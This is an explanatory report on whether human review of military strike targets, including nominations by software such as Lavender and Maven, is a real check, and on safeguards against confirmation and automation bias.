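The best-known claims about human review come from journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, which drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to a copy of the text in the AI Incident Database, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the Gaza war without requiring them to check why Lavender had listed someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. In the Guardian's version, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an officer says he did dozens of these checks a day and had "zero added-value as a human". Four of the six said that Lavender had at one stage listed as many as 37,000 men.

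At 20 seconds per name, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The officers' sources put the error rate at about 10 per cent. If that rate held for the whole list, 3,700 men would be wrongly listed. Ynet reports the sources' claim that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after a random sample showed 90 per cent accuracy. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that nobody has independently audited that figure.

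If the officers' account is right, what they checked matters even more than how long they took. Confirming that a target was male could reveal that a woman was using a suspect's phone, but not that the software had mistaken an innocent man for a fighter, because he would pass the check. The Predator crew had a similar problem with the label "military-aged male".

Israel's military, the IDF, rejects much of this account. In its response to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In June 2024, the IDF gave a further explanation, summarised in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, of Habsora, a separate system that suggests targets such as buildings. It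 said analysts had to investigate the suggestions themselves and get an authorised officer's approval.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and asks what vetting followed the machine's output. Officers under pressure may skip an independent examination that a directive requires, so the army's statement about its rules doesn't refute testimony about practice. But the officers who testified are anonymous, Fortune (2024) couldn't verify what they said, and they were describing the early part of the war. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They say this in a footnote citing a Washington Post investigation, and don't explain what was wrong with the officers' account. The 20-second check is therefore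 a serious allegation from people who say they did the work, but it hasn't been established as the average.

People can nominate targets carelessly without software. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises an October 2026 report in the newspaper Haaretz, in which a veteran said the army had brought reservists with no intelligence experience into its Targeting Directorate. He said anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook "was marked as a target".

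The American evidence is thinner. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven, in which an officer describes agreeing with the software's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media adds that he was sceptical at first and could see little of why the software had flagged each item. His speed doesn't prove that he was wrong to accept the detections, but Military Times, citing Defense Department data, puts Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent. If that figure applied to what he saw, accepting nearly everything would have let many mistakes through.

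The closest known parallel to Uruzgan happened in Syria in October 2019, during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle near the compound that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle. They killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

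As at Uruzgan, a commander on a dangerous raid sent helicopters against a vehicle he thought was a threat. But the published account describes Maven only as detecting the vehicle, not as classifying it as hostile. The commander may have judged it hostile himself because it was close to the raid. The account also doesn't explain what anyone checked before the helicopters fired. The case shows that software can bring suspicion on people who would otherwise have driven by unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the commander trusted the software too much.

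The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 made the question more urgent. Military Times reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One missile struck an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Sources told CNN that the military had used outdated intelligence that didn't show the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the target and whether a human had verified it, but they had received no official explanation by late March.

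Former officials blamed humans for giving the system stale data. They may be right, but the final review could still have been inadequate. The school had a website, and a wall had separated it from the base for about a decade, so a reviewer who asked what the building was now could have found out. Checking only that the coordinates matched the file would have missed the error.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told senators that "humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Both statements can be true, because a person can make the decision without making an independent judgement.

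### Could software make the last look better?

Software might also correct the kind of mistake the Predator crew made. It doesn't get tired, and it can examine the whole picture while a sensor operator concentrates on one truck. Kraus recounts an early American raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. None of the watchers at Uruzgan identified a woman before the strike, so a reliable second check of the video would have been valuable.

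One member of the Maven team claimed that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Maven played no part in that strike. Software might have noticed the child in the courtyard, but only about two minutes before the launch, and someone would still have had to act on the warning. Recognising a person or a jug is much easier than recognising that the person is an aid worker and the jug contains water.

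Software doesn't fear for friends on the ground or hope to use its last missile, which removes one possible source of bias from the nomination, but not from the reviewer. An Israeli officer quoted in TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier." People also choose the examples that software learns from, and if they label men who pray at dawn as fighters preparing to attack, the software may learn the same mistake. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions, but finds no sign that the army had a process for correcting Lavender's model while using it.

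Crews can also reject a correct warning. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress. The Predator crew disputed human reports of children and might have disputed a machine's too.

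Whether software reduces mistakes overall depends on what it replaces. Suppose people choosing targets would be wrong 300 times in 1,000, and the software only 100 times. If the reviewer checks human suspicions independently but defers to the software, he misses 60 of the 300 human mistakes and 80 of the software's 100. If human suspicions bias him just as strongly as the software does, as they seem to have done at Uruzgan, he misses 240 human mistakes, and the software is far safer. But if commanders use the software to attack three times as many targets, the software mistakes he misses also rise to 240.

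Outsiders can't yet do this calculation with real figures. The number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms remains classified. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Maven's arrival in Somalia in December 2017 and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. A rise in harm after that date wouldn't show that the software caused it, since the number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed.

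## Which safeguards make a last look a real test?

A last look tests a suspicion only if the observer could see something that would make him drop it. The Predator crew at Uruzgan didn't count even the absence of rifles in the passengers' favour. The main proposals are to add an observer who hasn't heard the suspicion, write down beforehand what would stop an attack, make someone test an innocent explanation, connect image analysts directly to the person who decides, replace loaded words such as "flanking", and give a red team the power to halt a strike. Nearly all the evidence for these proposals comes from students, forensic examiners and intelligence analysts, so it can show which ones are worth trying with drone crews but not how many mistaken strikes they would prevent.

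### An observer who hasn't heard the suspicion

A second observer would watch the same video without the radio or the chat, and without knowing why anyone was interested in the vehicles. He would write down how many people he could see, how big they were, what they were carrying and where they were going. A colleague would tell him about the intercepted radio talk only after he had done this. He could then revise his assessment, but the first version would stay on the record so the commander could compare the two.

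Forensic scientists call their version of this procedure linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner records the details of the crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's print, and must note any later changes to that record. This keeps the examiner from "finding" details in a smudge because he has just seen them in a clear print.

Experts need the protection too. In 2004 FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron used the case in an experiment published in 2006. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in an old case, but said it was the FBI's mistaken match. Three of the five now said the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and only one repeated the earlier verdict.

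Dror and Greg Hampikian reported a similar result for DNA in 2011. Two analysts who knew the background of a rape case had been unable to exclude a suspect from a mixed sample. Seventeen analysts at another laboratory then judged the same data without the background. Twelve excluded the suspect, four found the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts. The laboratories may have had different standards, so the background may not explain the whole difference. Both studies were small. They show that context can change an expert's judgement, but they don't show that a blind judgement is always right.

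Blind review keeps the context only from the observer. The commander can still use it, which matters because the Taliban really were gathering near Khod, and it would be foolish to decide about the vehicles without knowing that.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the radio talk suggests a 50 per cent chance that a vehicle carries fighters. A blind observer, who hasn't been told what to expect, reports a rifle 60 per cent of the time when he is watching fighters and 20 per cent of the time when he is watching travellers. His report triples the odds, so the commander should put the chance of fighters at 75 per cent. An observer who expects fighters reports a rifle 90 per cent of the time when he is watching fighters and 70 per cent of the time when he is watching travellers. His report multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, so the commander should put the chance at 56 per cent. A sighting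 is therefore weaker evidence when the observer already knows what everyone hopes to see.

The observer should still know about the country he is watching, including what people wear, when they pray and who carries a rifle. The 2010 study by the U.S. Department of Defense gives some support for this. Over four months, operations by international forces alone were about three times as likely to lead to civilian casualties as operations with Afghan partners. Troops told the study team that Afghans could make sense of local behaviour that foreigners found inexplicable. But the partnered operations may simply have been easier, according to the study, and the Afghan partners at Khod misread the convoy's headlights.

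It is hard to keep the suspicion from an observer, because he knows that a Predator wouldn't be following a car without a reason. Commanders could hide which cars are suspected by mixing in video of ordinary traffic, but that would take up analysts' time. Even an observer who didn't know about the suspicion could see only what the camera shows. Keeping him off the radio also wouldn't correct a misleading lesson from his training, such as the one about prayer.

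### Deciding beforehand what would call it off

As soon as someone raises a suspicion, the commander and the crew could write down what would make them stop treating the vehicles as a threat. At Uruzgan, the list might have included the vehicles passing the last road to Khod, the vehicles doubling their distance from the troops since the first sighting, or any report of a child. By the Predator pilot's estimate, the distance had doubled by about 07:20, almost an hour and a half before the strike.

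Medical researchers now usually use a similar safeguard. They register in advance the main outcome by which they will judge a treatment, so they can't pick a flattering one afterwards. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of 25 published after 2000, by which time researchers were registering their trials, only two did. Other things had also changed, such as the treatments given to comparison groups, so registration may explain only part of the drop. Still, the drop suggests that people have a lot of room to find what they want when they set the test after seeing the results.

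A list of signs that should pause a strike wouldn't have been enough on its own. The crew relabeled a child as an adolescent over the radio, and they could have done the same if a list had said "child". Someone outside the crew should decide whether a sign has appeared, and the signs should be measurable where possible, such as distance. An enemy who learned that children stop an attack might bring some along, so a sign should lead to a pause and a fresh assessment instead of permanent protection. Writing the list takes a few minutes. The larger drawback is that commanders will sometimes pause over a real enemy who meets one of the conditions.

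### Making someone test the innocent explanation

At 07:35 the Predator pilot wondered aloud whether the people in the vehicles were locals trying to get away, then dropped the idea. If he had been required to test it, he would have had to ask what fleeing locals would do next that fighters wouldn't, and send that question to the screeners.

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment described earlier. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as they could, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The students told to be unbiased still came away with more extreme views, while those told to consider the opposite did not. Considering the opposite also worked better in a second experiment, on the questions people choose to learn about a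 stranger's personality.

A drone crew could use almost the same question. When the sensor operator accepted a weapon report that he had barely heard, a colleague could have asked whether he would have believed it if the screeners had said "child". The question takes a few seconds and addresses the crew's double standard. But Lord and his colleagues tested students with nothing at stake, and an instruction that works for an hour in a laboratory may become rote when crews repeat it on every shift.

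Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who tried out psychological experiments on groups of analysts, designed a longer procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, marks how well each item fits each explanation, and sets aside the items that fit all of them. He then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour. For the convoy, the result might have looked like this:

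| What the watchers had heard or seen | A force coming to attack | Fighters leaving the area | Travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taliban radio talk about gathering fighters | Fits | Doubtful | Fits, if the speakers were elsewhere |
| Headlights on at night | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fits |
| Dawn prayer | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Reports of children | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fits |
| Driving past the roads to Khod | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
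| No heavy weapons after hours of watching | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fits |

The table makes the travellers look like the obvious answer, partly because anyone who fills it in now knows who they were. An analyst at the time who expected an attack could have written "fits" beside the headlights, and that bias would have carried through to the conclusion.

Trials of the method have been disappointing. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues tested it on 24 professionals, half of whom had experience in intelligence analysis, by asking them to explain the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. The method reduced confirmation bias only in the people without that experience. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. The analysts who had learned it didn't follow all the steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation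 bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. A short question about the opposite case therefore looks more promising for a crew than a full matrix, which would also be hard to fill in during a watch.

Training has produced better results. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested a computer game and an instructional video that taught people about several biases, including confirmation bias. The game reduced participants' bias scores by at least 32 per cent immediately and at least 24 per cent after two months or more. The video reduced them by about 19 per cent or more both times. The game gave people practice and personal feedback, which may explain its advantage.

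Those scores came from written problems, but a later study by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) came closer to real work. They gave graduate students an unannounced business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students who had already been trained were less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their first hypothesis. This is encouraging because nobody had reminded them about bias. But a written business case doesn't change while students work on it, and neither study shows that training would help a sensor operator judge a blurred shape at the end of a night shift.

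### Getting the disagreement through

These safeguards help only if the person who decides whether to strike hears the doubts. At Uruzgan, the screeners thought the vehicles were leaving, but the Predator crew did not pass this on. Screeners could have a direct radio link to the JTAC, or the crew could be required to read the screeners' messages to the JTAC word for word.

A direct line to the analysts would add radio traffic, and a commander who can hear gunfire and is watching for an ambush can't also follow everything that a room of analysts types. A sensible limit would be to let analysts break in only when they disagree with the crew's reports or see an agreed abort sign. The evidence for a direct line comes from strikes that went wrong, so it can't show how often the line would carry false alarms. At Uruzgan, the line would probably have helped more with the vehicles' direction than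 with the children, since the JTAC did hear about the children and decided they were old enough to fight.

Wording also matters. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car crash. They asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with "hit". The film showed no broken glass, but a week later 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" remembered seeing some, compared with seven of the 50 who had heard "hit". The experiment concerned memory, so it doesn't prove that loaded words change what people see on a live feed, but the JTAC had no feed and depended on other people's descriptions.

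A neutral report would describe what the camera shows before interpreting it. A listener who hears "three vehicles driving west, 11 kilometres from Khod" can ask whether they are coming back, whereas a speaker who says "flanking" has already assumed that they are. The speaker can still add that he suspects a flanking move, as long as he says it is his opinion.

Orders about vocabulary aren't enough on their own, though. According to the U.S. Department of Defense study, the international force in Afghanistan had issued an order on air support requests and "troops in contact" terminology in October 2009. Four months later, the ground force commander's precautionary "AirTIC" still reached the helicopter crews as a report of a firefight. The Pentagon has redacted the study's section called "Leading Language in Air Engagements". Elsewhere, the study quotes a former commander of the force as saying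 that "directives only get you so far", and that officers have to keep asking questions to show they are serious about the directives.

### A red team that can say stop

A red team's job is to challenge a plan. American doctrine, as quoted by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), defines it as an ad hoc group that can independently explore alternatives. The definition doesn't mention any power to stop a strike. Cowan, the lawyer at Kandahar, did much of what a red team should do, but his advice never reached the ground force commander.

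If the red team could halt a strike, the commander would have to answer its advice. That power would need limits, because nobody at a distant desk should be able to stop soldiers from returning fire. One workable version would let the team impose a short pause when no one was firing, which the commander could override only by giving his reason on a recorded line. The senior officers at Kandahar were asleep, so the team would also have to be awake, and its members would need access to the radio as well as the video.

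Red teams can become a formality if their objections seldom change anything, because people will learn to just wait for them to finish. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people produced better original thinking after facing someone who really disagreed than someone playing devil's advocate. This suggests giving the job to people who have formed their own view of the video, such as the blind observer, instead of assigning a member of the crew to argue the other side.

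An exercise can include a target that the commander knows to be wrong, without putting anybody at risk. How the team handles that target is more informative than how many strikes it halts, since even a useful team may halt few if most of its targets are genuine.

### Can troops afford the delay?

The objection that checking endangers troops is serious, because someone in Nevada or Kandahar who asked for another ten minutes wasn't risking their own life by waiting.

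In this case, however, waiting ten minutes would have added little risk. Even if the convoy had turned soon after 08:00 and driven straight at the troops at 16 kilometres an hour, it would have covered only 2.7 of the 12.8 kilometres between them in that time. Most of these checks can also be done while the crew watches.

The Kabul strike is a harder case, because a ten-minute pause once the Corolla had stopped near a crowded airport might have seemed reckless. The check should have happened earlier, while the car was parked at the aid office. Safeguards have to begin when suspicion first arises, because there may be no time for them by the end of a watch.

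An exemption for troops under fire is necessary but easy to misuse, even by accident, as the confusion over the AirTIC showed. Anyone who uses it should have to say whether somebody is firing at the troops now.

Experience in Afghanistan suggests that armed forces can use more restraint without giving up air support. According to the U.S. Department of Defense study, civilian casualties from air attacks fell by about half between the first six months of 2009 and the same months of 2010, even though more troops had arrived. Casualties from aeroplanes fell by 73 per cent and those from helicopters by 30 per cent, a smaller drop mainly because of the Uruzgan strike. McChrystal's Tactical Directive came into force between the two periods, but the study does not claim that it caused the fall. The figures also do not show how many attackers escaped, which is the loss that commanders worry about.

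### What the Pentagon adopted, and what is left

After the Kabul strike, Said recommended procedures to reduce the risk of confirmation bias, better sharing of information about the whole mission during a strike, and a review of how crews check for civilians beforehand. The summary published by the Air Force Inspector General lists these recommendations but doesn't describe the procedures. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said meant them only for defensive strikes in towns and cities when time was short. Read strictly, they wouldn't have covered Uruzgan, where the convoy was on a mountain road.

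The Pentagon went further in August 2022 with its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan had 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions, and a deadline of September 2025. Objective 5 was to reduce target misidentification and cognitive bias. In December 2023 a department-wide instruction made civilian protection standing policy, assigned responsibilities and set procedures.

The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Army had revived a red team school, which held its first course in autumn 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command created its own training on cognitive bias and required it in mission rehearsals and before deployment. But regional commands still needed clear training on bias and common standards for positive identification, 16 years after McHale complained that crews misused the term. The inspectors also doubted that the Joint Staff had met the plan's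 aim of using the same words for levels of certainty everywhere. Shared wording might have mattered to a pilot who added "possible" to a report.

These findings are counts of courses and documents, not of mistakes avoided. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals to measure the plan's effects. The Pentagon didn't agree, so there is no official measure of whether Objective 5 made misidentification rarer before work on it stalled.

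Work on the plan stalled in February 2025, when the acting head of policy at the Pentagon and the secretary of the Army each proposed big cuts. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the Army had stopped paying for red team instructors and the plan's steering committee hadn't met since December 2024. The inspectors found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the deadline, although the Joint Staff insists that it completed one by setting up the steering committee. They rated Objective 5 "at risk". But the former chief of harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" because it played down the damage.

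Senior commanders had argued against abolishing the programme. According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, Hegseth offered them a 65 per cent cut in staff, a small office in Washington or abolition. Nine commands chose the 65 per cent cut as the least bad option, and two rejected all three. Central Command, which is responsible for strikes in the Middle East, warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Its role makes the warning useful evidence against the claim that such safeguards only get in the way, although the officials were defending their staff and had predicted the increase rather than measured it.

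By the start of the war with Iran, the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command had one specialist left of its 16, though it said it needed at least nine. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Center fell from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and still had no more than nine in July 2026. The Center had also developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Some senators have asked whether the cuts contributed to the Minab school strike. They may have, since these staff did work such as checking a building's current use, but nobody has shown that the missing staff would have reviewed that target.

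Most of the staff are gone, but the legal duties remain. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to have a civilian casualty policy and to run the Center, although the Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the second requirement. The 2023 instruction was still official policy when the inspector general reported in May 2026, with a review due by the end of the year. The Pentagon's head of policy says the Center complies with the law because it still has full-time staff. The inspectors weren't satisfied and wrote that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction. Adam Smith, a senior House Democrat quoted in Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, told the Army's leadership that it was breaking the law.

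A partial recovery is possible. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff, and ProPublica reports that the commanders backed him. But in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of an international group on protecting civilians that it had helped to found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

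### Checking a machine's nominations

The same safeguards could work, with a few changes, when software proposes the target. The reviewer would describe the person or building before seeing the software's label, score or draft justification, which would leave less room for automation bias. The reviewer would then have to say what else the target might be and check at least one fact that could prove the software wrong, such as who uses the building today. The abort signs would go into the system before it produced any names, so that nobody could loosen them to keep up the number of targets.

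Scale is the main obstacle. A ten-minute blind look at each of 5,000 targets a day, the rate that Maven can reportedly handle, would take 833 hours a day. That would require 104 people on eight-hour shifts, more people than Colby has proposed for the entire civilian protection programme. A military that wouldn't staff this could nominate fewer targets. Or it could save the full procedure for places where civilians live and for a random sample of the rest, but then most nominations would get a weaker check.

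Software makes it easier to test reviewers with planted mistakes. A commander can insert nominations he knows are wrong, lock them so that nobody can fire on them, and count how many his reviewers catch. Airports do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Out of 20 planted mistakes, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors would find about 16. One who catches 20 per cent would find about four, and would have less than a 1 in 300 chance of finding ten or more. Unlike an approval rate, this count would show whether reviewers were testing the software's suggestions or just agreeing with them. The planted mistakes would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, because a reviewer who notices a tractor labelled as a tank may still miss an aid worker filling containers with water.
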